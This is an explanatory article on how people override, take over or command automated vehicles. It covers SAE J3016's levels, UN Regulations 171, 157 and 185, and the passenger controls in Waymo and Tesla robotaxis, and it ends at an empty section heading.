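# Passenger control, override and human takeover in automated vehicles

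## Levels of driving automation and who may command what

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which hardware and software perform some or all of the driving. The term covers both a family car that keeps its lane and its distance on a motorway while the driver supervises and a robotaxi with no steering wheel. A person inside may be able to choose where the vehicle goes, make it stop, or take over the driving. These are separate powers, although people often group them together as "human control". For example, a passenger in a robotaxi with no steering wheel may be able to change the destination and ask for a stop, but cannot steer.

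How much a person can command depends first on how the designers divided the work between person and machine. The common vocabulary for that division comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. It is published by SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. SAE first issued J3016 in January 2014, adopting most of a scheme that the German Federal Highway Research Institute had published the year before and adding a level for cars that can drive themselves anywhere. The early work focused on a shared technical terminology. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) recounts that later editions paid more attention to the human roles.

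### The driving task

All the levels are defined in terms of the driving task (SAE's full term is "dynamic driving task"). It consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users.

SAE International deliberately excludes choosing a destination from the driving task. It divides driving into three kinds of effort, following a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon. Strategic effort is deciding whether, when and where to travel, and by which route. Tactical effort is handling the vehicle in traffic, which includes deciding when to overtake, what speed to choose and when to check the mirrors. Operational effort is making the continuous, split-second corrections that keep a car in its lane. The driving task includes tactical and operational effort but not strategic effort.

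A person can command the route at any level of automation without driving, just as someone who tells a taxi driver "the station, please" is not driving the taxi. J3016 leaves strategic decisions to the "user", but in a fleet the user who makes them may be a dispatcher rather than the passenger, and the dispatcher's software can pick the timing, the route and even the destination. Passengers on a fixed-route campus shuttle can decide little beyond where to get off.

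### Who drives, who watches, who acts

SAE International's six levels differ in who drives while the system is on, who watches the road, and who acts when something goes wrong. The table lists these responsibilities for each level, along with the role the level assigns to a person in the driver's seat and to a person at a distance.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Acting when something goes wrong | Person in the driver's seat | Person at a distance |
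| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver | Remote driver |
| 1 | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Driver | Remote driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Driver | Remote driver |
| 3 | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Fallback-ready user | Remote fallback-ready user |
| 4 | System | System | System | Passenger | Dispatcher or remote assistant |
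| 5 | System | System | System | Passenger | Dispatcher or remote assistant |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. The driver must supervise throughout, even if a Level 2 system does all the steering and braking for an hour. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, and J3016 calls it an automated driving system (ADS). A level applies to the feature in use, so one car can offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and valet parking at Level 4. The person's role changes each time a different feature engages.

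Every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. A typical domain might be slow motorway traffic in fair weather with clear lane markings. A Level 5 feature can drive in any conditions that a typically skilled human driver could manage, which excludes a white-out or a flooded road. Even a robotaxi that drives very well is therefore Level 4 if it works only within one city.

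The "something goes wrong" column covers the fallback, J3016's term for the response when a failure prevents the system from doing its part or when the vehicle is about to leave its operational design domain. Levels 3 and 4 differ in who must be able to perform it. A Level 3 system issues a takeover request and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The fallback-ready user, who has had no duty to watch the road, must then either drive on or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A Level 4 system must reach that state by itself if nobody helps. Some Level 3 cars can pull onto an empty hard shoulder unaided, but they are still Level 3 if they cannot do so whenever necessary.

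A car can reach a "minimal risk condition" by stopping on the shoulder or, depending on what has failed and where, even in its lane of travel. A Level 3 car may also stop in its lane if the person never responds to the takeover request, but SAE International classifies that as an optional "failure mitigation strategy", not a minimal risk condition.

J3016 illustrates the difference between monitoring and receptivity with a fire alarm, which a person can notice ringing without having watched it. At Level 3, the fallback-ready user must be receptive in this sense to takeover requests, and also to failures that anyone in the seat would feel, such as a burst tyre, even if no request comes. The user is not expected to notice a silent failure, which produces neither a warning nor a jolt. From Level 3 upwards, the system is responsible for checking its own performance.

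### People who help from a distance

News reports easily confuse remote assistance with remote driving. In remote assistance, a person gives advice or information to an ADS that has met a situation it cannot manage, and the ADS continues driving. In SAE International's example, a vehicle stops for a large object in its lane, and the remote assistant sees through the vehicle's cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and has the authority to overrule the ADS.

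A remote driver can be close to the car or even inside it. Someone in the back seat who parks the car by holding down a button on the key fob is a remote driver, because that person is watching for obstacles and can stop the car by releasing the button. An ADS designed to rely, even occasionally, on a remote human to perform the fallback is a Level 3 system, whatever its operator calls it.

The third role is the dispatcher, who puts driverless vehicles into service and sends them to their destinations. One employee may dispatch and assist vehicles in the same shift, but J3016 treats these as separate roles, so giving a vehicle a new destination is never remote assistance. J3016 does not cover how well remote assistants should be trained. In August 2026, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme affiliated with SAE, announced a voluntary best practice on their training,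 qualification and assessment (AVSC, 2026).

### Where to go, stop, and let me drive

These roles help distinguish the three commands. "Go there instead" changes the strategic plan, "Stop" ends or interrupts the trip, and "Let me drive" moves the driving task from the system to a person. Many people would phrase the last command as "give me control", but SAE International strongly discourages using "control" this loosely because the word has many technical, legal and popular meanings.

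Choosing a destination lies outside the driving task, so changing it works in much the same way at every level, but who carries out the change varies. At Level 2 the driver may follow a new route on the screen but still has to supervise every turn. At Level 3 the new route may soon leave the operational design domain, in which case the system will issue a takeover request. At Level 4 the new destination has to lie within the domain if the system is to drive all the way there. At Level 5 the system can use any road that a competent driver could manage.

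The levels differ more sharply in how the person inside can stop the vehicle. J3016 describes no separate stop command at Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver brakes, and a Level 3 user decides whether and how to reach a minimal risk condition, which in practice means taking over and parking the car. At Levels 4 and 5, a passenger's request for a minimal risk condition is one of the events that trigger the fallback, which the system can perform itself. This is a pull-over request, in which the passenger decides that the vehicle should stop and the system decides where.

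J3016 also mentions an emergency stop lever for vehicles without driving controls. Pulling it may make the ADS seek a shoulder, or it may make the vehicle stop in its path. So a control with "emergency stop" written on it need not produce an emergency stop in the strict sense, a halt at once wherever the vehicle is. And SAE's wording is only that passengers "may be able to" demand a stop in this way. (What robotaxi buttons actually do is a question about particular products.)

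The rules for "let me drive" are the ones most worth knowing exactly:

- At Level 2 the system disengages immediately when the driver asks. The driver was responsible all along, so there is nothing to negotiate.
- At Level 3 the system also disengages immediately on request. SAE International derives this from the user's role. The person may have to respond to a fault that the ADS does not monitor, such as broken suspension, and could not do so if the system held on to the wheel.
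- At Levels 4 and 5 the system may delay. It may also have no way for a person to drive at all, and designers may rule out human takeover deliberately to reduce the risk of a crash.

J3016 gives two examples of why delaying the handover can make sense. A Level 4 car in a tight bend may hand over control gradually, as the person's steering shows that they are fully engaged. A Level 4 car in a fast convoy with small gaps may leave the convoy before handing over, since a human might not be able to drive safely that close to the vehicle ahead.

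A Level 4 or 5 system disengages only once a person is driving or the vehicle has reached a minimal risk condition, so the vehicle stays under control even if the human does nothing. Under J3016, a Level 3 system disengages "an appropriate time" after its takeover request, whether or not anyone has taken over. Level 3 systems are designed on the assumption that the person will respond. A Level 4 motorway car may also alert its passenger that the motorway is ending, so that the passenger can drive the rest of the trip, but if the passenger is asleep, the car stops by itself.

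### One motorway, three vehicles

Take one traveller, uneasy at 90 km/h because a lorry in the next lane keeps drifting towards her.

The person at the wheel of a Level 2 car is the driver, so if a lorry makes her uneasy, she should already have been watching it. She can brake or steer away, and the system yields at once, although the force needed to override it differs from car to car. If she wants to stop, she drives to the next safe place to do so. Her unease is part of her job, since supervising means noticing possible hazards before the system makes a mistake.

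A driver in a Level 3 car may be reading while the system drives, and she has done nothing wrong if she notices a lorry late. She can still take the wheel immediately. If the system starts the takeover, it keeps driving for several seconds while she looks up, but J3016 gives her no such margin if she starts it herself. She may then be driving when she knows least about the traffic around her. Immediate takeover protects her if the system has an undetected fault, but it also lets her take over too early.

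This car is also the hardest of the three to justify commercially. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's 7 Series facelift, and forecasts that Mercedes-Benz will drop its own from the S-Class and EQS facelifts. It attributes this to high cost, weak demand, narrow operating conditions and the liability that makers take on.

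In a robotaxi without driving controls, she is a passenger and cannot steer. She can ask for a stop if the product offers one, but on a motorway with no free shoulder the vehicle might halt in a live lane, which is arguably more dangerous than continuing to drive beside a lorry. Asking for a new destination just off the next exit might be better, if the operator allows it. She may also be able to speak to someone at the company, since J3016 lists responding to customers among fleet operations. Her nervousness alone would not call for remote assistance, which is for situations that the ADS cannot manage.

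### What a level does and does not establish

J3016 classifies designs. It is not a safety standard or a law, SAE International writes that it "imposes no requirements", and its level numbers do not rank safety or merit. The maker assigns the level, and no set of tests can conclusively verify it, because a level describes what the system and the person are supposed to do. For example, a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still classified as the fallback-ready user, and a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when a test driver is on board.

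SAE rejects fractional and qualified levels for the same reason. The car industry uses them anyway, and S&P Global describes a growing market in hands-free systems sold as "Level 2+" or "L2++". Someone behind the wheel of a Level 2+ car is still a driver who must supervise at all times.

Older editions of SAE's taxonomy still circulate, and they differ from the current one on points that bear on who must act. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), for instance, a minimal risk condition is only "a condition", with no requirement that the vehicle be stable or stopped. SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised the text together in 2021. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support among the main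 changes. The 2021 edition appears to be the latest in print. The British standards catalogue marks the technically equivalent ISO/SAE version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review. A project entry at the German standards body, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, shows that work on a successor began in August 2023.

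In August 2026 China's industry ministry announced a mandatory national standard on the safety of automated driving, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The Russian car site Motorpage reports in *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей* that the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and obliges makers of Level 3 cars to provide instant handover to the driver. If that account is right, China will legally require behaviour that J3016 only describes.

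J3016 also gives no guidance on showing that a system is safe. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* gives such guidance for Level 3 and Level 4 features, and takes its definitions of the levels from ISO's counterpart to J3016. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the design assigns a person a task, as at Levels 2 and 3, the safety case needs evidence that people actually do it.

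## How a driver overrides or takes over a Level 2 or Level 3 car

In countries that apply the UN's 1958 agreement on vehicle rules, such as Germany and Japan, a maker needs approval for a new type of car, and the approval authority checks the design against UN regulations. These specify what a car must do when a person acts, and how long it must wait for a person who does nothing. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in the Official Journal of the European Union, covers Level 2. For Level 3, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers "automated lane keeping systems" on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier against oncoming traffic. Both regulations set requirements for makers, so evidence of whether drivers take over has to come from experiments and crash records.

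### Brake, steering, accelerator and switch

Both regulations treat steering and speed as separate functions, so a driver can override one and leave the other running. This is routine in a Level 2 car. If the driver brakes harder than the system, Regulation 171 requires the system to give up control of speed until the driver takes a separate action to restart it. The steering assistance may continue, in which case the car keeps itself in lane while the driver works the pedals, and the feature operates at Level 1.

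If the driver presses the accelerator for more acceleration than the system is providing, she overrides it temporarily, and afterwards the system goes back to controlling the speed. Steering overrides the lane keeping but can leave the speed control on. The system may also stay fully on during small steering corrections, such as swerving slightly to avoid a pothole. The driver can switch the whole system off at any time.

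At Level 3, the effect of braking depends on whether the driver is holding the wheel. If she is holding it and brakes harder than the system, Regulation 157 requires the whole system to deactivate. If she isn't holding it, her braking still takes priority, but the system starts a takeover request and keeps steering, so that sudden braking doesn't leave the car with nobody steering.

At Level 3, too, pressing the accelerator may override the system's speed control, but it must not make the system breach the regulation's other requirements, such as the safe following distance. Switching on the indicator starts a takeover request. Steering past a set threshold while holding the wheel deactivates the whole system, including the speed control.

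The off switch needs more protection at Level 3 than at Level 2. The Level 3 switch must stay visible whenever the system is on, and it must prevent accidental use, for instance by requiring a long press, a double press or two simultaneous presses. The manufacturer must also ensure that the driver is in control of the steering when the system turns off. One accepted way is to put the switch on the steering wheel.

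When a driver switches off a Level 3 system, they must drive the car manually. Regulation 157 forbids the car from switching automatically to any other function that keeps steering or holding speed, so it does not drop to Level 2. A corrective steering function may fade out gradually while the driver gets used to steering again. Emergency braking, stability control and similar safety systems must stay on.

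### How much force an override should take

Designers have to choose how much force on the steering wheel ends automation. If the force is too low, a knee or a dropped bag can end it by accident, and if it is too high, a driver has to struggle against the wheel to avoid something the system missed. One of the two regulations limits how low this force can be, and the other limits how high.

Regulation 171 limits the force needed to override the steering in a Level 2 car to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag hanging from the rim. On a steering wheel 38 cm across, that is a torque of about 9.5 newton-metres. For Level 3, Regulation 157 requires a "reasonable threshold" that prevents unintentional override, but gives no maximum figure. The threshold must include a specified force and duration, and the maker must justify the values to the technical service that tests the car.

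The difference makes sense because an accidental override at Level 2 hands the steering to someone who should already be supervising it. At Level 3, the person may be writing an email and the car has no driver-assistance mode to fall back on, so an accidental override at 130 km/h could leave nobody driving.

Regulation 157 also requires the threshold to vary with whether the person is attentive. A car can treat the person as attentive if it confirms that they are looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors, or that their head movements are directed at driving. The regulation does not specify which way the force should vary, but presumably an attentive person should need less. This is a sensible compromise, although it makes the steering depend partly on a camera. If the camera misreads the gaze of a driver who has spotted a hazard, the wheel may be harder to turn when the driver needs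 to avoid it.

The regulation's introduction states that the driver can override the system "at any time", but the detailed provisions limit this. The system may reduce or suppress a person's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may delay deactivation until the danger has passed. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, the manufacturer may use a different strategy if the technical service has assessed it.

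Suppressing the driver's input would help if a startled driver grabbed the wheel and swerved towards a lorry, but it would do harm if the lorry existed only in the sensor data. SAE International argued for immediate disengagement at Level 3 because the driver may be responding to a fault the system does not monitor. Regulation 157 lets the system overrule the driver based on its own detection, which in such a case may be what has failed.

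### What happens when a Level 3 car asks

Regulation 157 has been in force since 22 January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. The original text limited speed to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page on a site that tracks UN vehicle rule-making, records the proposal that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes. Those amendments took effect in January 2023, and the sequence below follows the amended version.

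The system can issue a takeover request when the car nears a known limit, such as its motorway exit, or meets roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. A fault can also trigger a request, as can the driver unbuckling the seat belt or leaving the seat for more than a second. The system must keep driving during the request. It may slow the car but may not stop it unless the traffic situation requires it to.

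The table shows the minimum sequence if nobody responds. The distances assume that the car holds its speed for the first 10 seconds and then brakes at a constant 4 m/s², the regulation's normal maximum for this kind of stop.

| Time since the request | What the car must do | Distance covered from 60 km/h | Distance covered from 130 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | Give a visual warning plus a sound, a vibration or both | 0 m | 0 m |
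| 4 s at the latest | Escalate the warning and include one that the person can feel | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin its own stop, with hazard lights on | 167 m | 361 m |
| About 14 s from 60 km/h, 19 s from 130 km/h | Reach a standstill | 201 m | 524 m |

For a planned event, Regulation 157 requires the car to issue a takeover request early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. A car holding 130 km/h must therefore issue the request more than half a kilometre before its exit, based on the calculation in the table. It could issue the request later if it slowed down first.

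An unplanned event offers no such guarantee, because the system only has to make the request on detecting the problem. If a load falls from a lorry 100 m ahead, a car at 130 km/h will cover that distance in under three seconds. The person's 10 seconds are no help there, and the system has to brake or steer for itself. So the 10 seconds are the minimum wait before the car begins its own stop, and they should not be read as a promised time budget for avoiding a hazard. (How long people actually take to resume driving is a question for experiments.)

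After a severe failure, such as a sudden loss of tyre pressure or of the power supply, the car may begin its stop immediately instead of waiting the 10 seconds. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures lead to this.

As soon as a takeover request begins, the car must suspend films, games and other non-driving activities on its built-in screens, though this doesn't stop the driver from reading a book or using their own phone. The driver can complete the takeover by holding the wheel while steering or braking hard enough to override the system. They can also just take hold of the wheel, but the system must then confirm that they are paying attention, rather than looking at a phone, before it deactivates.

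If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, Regulation 157 requires the car to perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre" and stop. The car must stop in the safest place it can reach in the circumstances, which might be a hard shoulder, the slowest lane or its own lane. Any car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre. Once the car has stopped, the hazard lights stay on and the system switches off, and nobody can reactivate it until the next engine start. J3016 treats this stop as optional for a Level 3 car.

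### How the car checks that someone is available

A takeover request is useless if the driver is asleep, so a Level 3 car has to monitor the driver whenever the system is on. Regulation 157 requires at least two signs within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. These can include blinking, open eyes, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or the use of a control that only the driver can reach. If the car detects fewer than two, it must warn the driver at once, and it must issue a takeover request if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

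If a person faints just after giving the last two signs that she is available, the car can take 30 seconds to classify her as unavailable, another 15 to make the takeover request, and at least 10 more before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h, it travels almost 2 km in those 55 seconds. A maker can design a faster response, since the system is allowed to classify the person as unavailable at any time. The delay is tolerable only if the system can drive without help throughout.

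Availability is also a much weaker condition than attention. A driver absorbed in a film still blinks and shifts in her seat, so the system counts her as available. Her role at Level 3 allows this, but the monitoring gives very little indication of how well she will drive once she takes the wheel. The system checks her gaze only at the handover, and looking at the road ahead does not prove that she has understood the traffic.

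### Level 2 warnings serve a different purpose

A Level 2 car monitors the driver to keep her watching the road. Under Regulation 171, the timer starts when she looks away or lets go of the wheel, whether or not the system is having difficulty.

At speeds above 10 km/h, the car must warn a driver whose eyes have been off the road for five seconds. Within three more seconds it must escalate the warning with a sound or vibration, and within another five it must alert the driver to resume unassisted control. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin its response to an unavailable driver, which brings it to a safe stop, no later than 10 seconds after the first escalated warning. The response can therefore begin as late as 18 seconds after the driver looked away, in which time a car at 130 km/h travels 650 m.

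The time limits for taking hands off the wheel are looser. The first warning comes after five seconds, or up to 10 if the system can confirm that the driver is not looking away. The warning must escalate within 10 seconds, and the unavailability response must follow within another 10. If a driver causes more than one such response in a trip, the system must lock the driver out until the next start.

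The risk during these 18 seconds differs from that in the Level 3 sequence, even though the times sound comparable. A Level 3 system must handle every situation while it waits for the driver, but a Level 2 system does not have to. A driver who looks at her phone for four seconds at 130 km/h covers 144 m without any warning. If the Level 2 system then fails, Regulation 171 does not give her 10 seconds to take over, but it requires the failure to remain controllable given her reaction time and calls for the system to reduce its assistance gradually where that is safe.

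The regulation also requires a driver who has looked away to look back at a relevant part of the scene for only 200 milliseconds, or longer if the situation requires it. Looking at the dashboard does not count. Makers must have a way to deal with drivers who repeatedly glance up and away again. Regulation 171's introduction acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver is watching the road but thinking about something else. Some drivers deliberately defeat the monitoring, and both regulations require makers to guard against foreseeable misuse and tampering.

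The 2024 text left its provisions on hands-off driving blank. Newer UN rules permit hands-off driving, which has alarmed the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* argues that drivers become less attentive as systems become more capable, while remaining legally responsible for everything the car does. Regulation 171 also warns of overreliance, noting that a better system is likely to reduce the driver's supervision over time. The disagreement is about whether cameras and warnings can compensate for this loss of attention.

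### Regulation 185 and the fallback user

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-rules forum voted for two matching sets of rules on automated driving systems. The first, UN Regulation 185, falls under the 1958 agreement, whose parties recognise each other's approvals. The second, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as global technical regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. The 1998 agreement does not provide for mutual recognition, according to AFP's report in The Korea Herald. Twelve parties, including all the largest car markets, voted for the global regulation and three abstained, according to the session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

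Regulation 185 is legally still a draft because the June vote did not complete its adoption, which may be why press reports have differed on when it takes effect. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the parties have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day. That day appears to be 30 January 2027, which fits the January date a UN official gave AFP.

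The UN regulation on automated driving systems is much broader than Regulation 157. It covers passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes and some lighter categories, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It also relies less on fixed tests. Makers must show through a safety case that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's law-firm summary, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

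The drafting papers call a person who may have to take over the "fallback user". One provision concerns continuous information that would enable a user to take over, such as ambient lighting or changes of dashboard colour, according to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs. Draft guidance would let a system with a fallback user respond to a police officer's instructions by transferring control to that user. The final edits replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", and GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) confirms that late changes affected the fallback requirements.

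Another provision refers to the user looking at "the driving task relevant area". The proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says this area includes the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display, and that looking at one zone may be enough in some situations while others call for several. Under Regulation 171, by contrast, a driver who stares at the dashboard counts as looking away. The two rules have different purposes, since someone about to take over may need to read the instruments, but a glance at the speedometer is poor evidence that a person has seen the car in front.

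Draft guidance also encourages makers to test takeovers with participants who represent the expected users, not only engineers, and to explain how many they chose. The drafters removed references to user numbers and statistical methods from the guidance on a separate paragraph, which concerns whether tests of the fallback response are sufficient. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date for the guidance, some weeks after the regulation itself should enter into force.

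Regulators have not settled whether a car may hand over from automated driving to driver assistance. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* records that Germany and the UK proposed permitting it in December 2025. By May 2026 the working group had listed both this transition and deactivation among the existing items that need amendment or improvement. There is a reasonable case for allowing it, because a tired driver may cope better with a car that still helps with the steering than with one that suddenly stops helping. But the driver may not notice the change and may go back to her email in a car that now needs constant supervision.

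China plans to go further than the global regulation. Its industry ministry told Xinhua, in *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), that mandatory national standards would build on it with more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4 and stronger rules on training and informing users. The standard the ministry announced in August follows from this work. If Motorpage is right that this standard requires instant handover at Level 3, its drafters will have to account for a person who asks for control before being ready to use it. Regulation 157 handles that problem through gaze checks and delays.

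### The Level 3 cars themselves

Few private buyers have had the chance to use these procedures. The best-known Level 3 systems in Europe are Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which has German approval for up to 95 km/h, and BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which works at up to 60 km/h. Both limits are well below the 130 km/h that Regulation 157 allows.

BMW is withdrawing its system and Mercedes-Benz is expected to follow, partly because demand is low. The speed limits help explain this, since a system that works only up to 60 km/h is useful on a motorway mainly in traffic jams.

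A car's legal status can vary between countries even if it has UN approval. In Great Britain, the government keeps a separate list of vehicles that count as self-driving, which appears in the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. A driver who takes a Level 3 car across a border may therefore have to supervise a system that she did not have to supervise in the country she left.

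## What a passenger can command in a driverless car

Level 2 and Level 3 cars need a person in the driver's seat. Passengers in a driverless taxi have no part in the driving, so the company that runs it decides what they can command. In practice, they can mostly just choose a destination, end the trip early and call for help.

Some driverless taxis, including Waymo's Jaguars, have a steering wheel and pedals. Thubron's *Future robotaxis may not need brake pedals under new proposal* lists Amazon's Zoox and Tesla's Cybercab as vehicles designed without them. Passengers are not supposed to drive either kind, but US law treats the two very differently, which has led to a dispute over whether a passenger should have a brake.

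### Waymo's app, screen and support line

A Waymo passenger gives most commands by tapping the company's phone app or a screen in the car. According to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*, the app lets a passenger change the destination, pull the car over or cancel the trip. In Austin, customers book Waymo cars through Uber. PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber* describes a ride there in which the reviewer could also change or add stops on a console between the front seats.

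| What the passenger wants | How to ask | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To set off | Tap "Start ride" on the screen or in the app | The car begins the trip |
| A different destination | Change it in the app | The car drives there, if Waymo serves the area |
| An extra stop | Add it on the in-car console | The car includes the stop in the trip |
| To get out early | Tap "Pull over" in the app or on the screen | The car looks for a safe place to stop |
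| To speak to someone | Tap "Support" on the screen or call from the app | Waymo's support staff talk to the passenger |
| To drive | Waymo does not allow it | The ride stops if the passenger touches the wheel |

The passenger chooses the destination but not the route, which Waymo leaves to the car's software. J3016 classifies both as strategic decisions, so the passenger and the system share them. A passenger who knows that a road floods in heavy rain can pick a different destination or call Support, but she can't tell the car to take the next left, as she could with a taxi driver.

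Waymo's passengers also don't need a driving licence. Adults can ride alone, and teenagers aged 13 to 17 with a teen account can do so in the Phoenix and Nashville areas. So any command Waymo offers has to be safe when used by someone who has never driven.

### From the tap to the halt

Waymo's "Pull over" button makes a pull-over request. Waymo's *In-car features* describes the steps:

1. The passenger taps "Pull over" in the app, or finds the option under the cabin preferences on the in-car screen.
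2. The car looks for a safe spot and stops there. The passenger can cancel the request in the meantime.
3. Support may call the passenger to check that everything is all right, unless the ride was almost over anyway.

Waymo sets no limit on how long the car may search for a safe place to stop. The search might take a few seconds on a city street with free kerb space, but on a freeway with no usable shoulder the car might have to continue to the next exit, covering 1.75 km every minute at 105 km/h. The delay will hardly bother a passenger who only wants to get out, but if a passenger thinks the car is heading into danger, it may not stop in time.

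So the car will not stop on demand at a place that its software classifies as unsafe, and tapping "Pull over" doesn't entitle the passenger to a stop in a live lane. However, Waymo tells passengers that the car may pull over on its own or, if necessary, stop in the road when the system determines that this is the safest course.

The button's position also suggests that Waymo designed it more for changes of plan than for emergencies. It is in the cabin preferences, where passengers adjust the temperature and music, and the help page describes it as a way "to end your ride early". A frightened passenger who has never used the menu may find it quicker to call Support, but she then has to explain the problem before anything happens.

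### A steering wheel that passengers may not touch

Waymo lets passengers use only the screens, seat controls and windows. Even when the car stops unexpectedly, Waymo asks them to stay belted in and not to touch the steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. If the car can't continue by itself, a Waymo employee in a yellow safety vest comes and drives the passenger to the destination.

The pedals in Waymo's cars work, but only its staff may use them. PYMNTS reports that the ride stops if a passenger touches the wheel or sits in the driver's seat. In a Level 3 car, the same action could transfer the driving to her. J3016 permits this difference by letting designers of Level 4 systems rule out human takeover.

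Grabbing the wheel is, in effect, a second way to stop the car, but Waymo tells passengers not to do it. PYMNTS does not report whether the car stops in its lane or pulls over first, so passengers can't count on this as an emergency brake.

### The Cybercab's on-screen joystick

Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, but a person can still drive it. On 7 and 8 September 2026, days after the service opened in Austin, two riders posted videos of a control panel on the car's touchscreen. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026) describes a grey box in the bottom left corner. Swiping up and down would apparently move the car forwards and backwards, and swiping sideways would turn it. Buttons beside the box stop the car and sound the horn.

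Neither rider managed to move the car. Matthew Skrzypczak suspected he was not supposed to see the panel, and David Moss found that the screen's usual apps had stopped working. Both cars seem to have been near Tesla Supercharger stations, and both riders guessed that this was why the panel appeared. That would make sense if employees use the joystick to move a car the last few metres to a plug.

Tesla also intends the function for emergencies. A police officer or firefighter has to call Tesla's support line and show a badge before Tesla unlocks it, according to Jalopnik, which relies on a report by the car site InsideEVs about Tesla's manual for first responders.

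Tesla has good reasons for withholding this control from passengers. Steering by swiping on a flat screen gives the driver no feel for the wheels, and even someone with practice would find it a poor way to avoid a crash. It suits moving a stationary car out of the way at walking pace. Unlocking it takes a phone call, which is tolerable when an ambulance crew wants to clear a junction but no use to a passenger in a moving car.

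The videos do show that a company can take out the steering wheel and still need a person to move the car now and then. They also show a weakness of software controls. A steering wheel is either in the car or not, but whether a passenger can reach a hidden panel depends on the software being in the right mode, and in these two cars the panel appeared when it should not have. (The lock on the driving function held in both cases.)

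### What the industry recommended in 2020

Car makers and technology companies had considered passenger stops years before the Cybercab. In a best practice on "passenger-initiated emergency trip interruption", the AVSC (2020) concluded that passengers should have some way to act in what they see as an emergency. It acknowledged that the industry had not agreed on how to balance this power against unexpected results in moving traffic.

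The document recommends one or both of two features for every fleet vehicle that only an ADS can drive. WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the definitions:

- An emergency stop lets the passenger send a command that brings the vehicle to a controlled stop. The fleet's staff may restart the vehicle afterwards.
- An emergency call connects the passenger to the fleet's staff, who can reroute the vehicle or have it pull over.

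The AVSC also wanted these features to be noticeably different from ordinary commands such as a route change, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2020). Waymo's "Pull over" option is the ordinary command for ending a trip, according to its help page.

Edward Straub, then the AVSC's executive director, compared the idea to a lift, where people accept that they aren't in control but expect to be able to stop it and ask for help. The comparison works well for the call button but less well for the stop button, because a lift that stops between floors is a nuisance, while a car that stops on a road could be hit from behind by traffic travelling at 100 km/h.

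*Passenger initiated Emergency Stop* (2019) sets out how a vehicle should stop within its own lane on a passenger's command. The vehicle brakes in a controlled way, may switch on its hazard lights, and stays put until someone such as the fleet operator authorises it to move. If it may be there for a long time, it needs a way to hold itself still that works without power to the automated system. It could also warn the passengers, by text or voice, that other vehicles may be passing close by, which matters because people who have just stopped a car in a fright will probably want to get out.

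The AVSC says it wants passengers to have this power because it builds public trust. That is a reasonable motive for fitting a stop button, but a button can reassure people without making them safer. A maker that relies on the button in a safety case also has to show that the stops prevent more harm than they cause.

### The US proposal to drop the brake pedal

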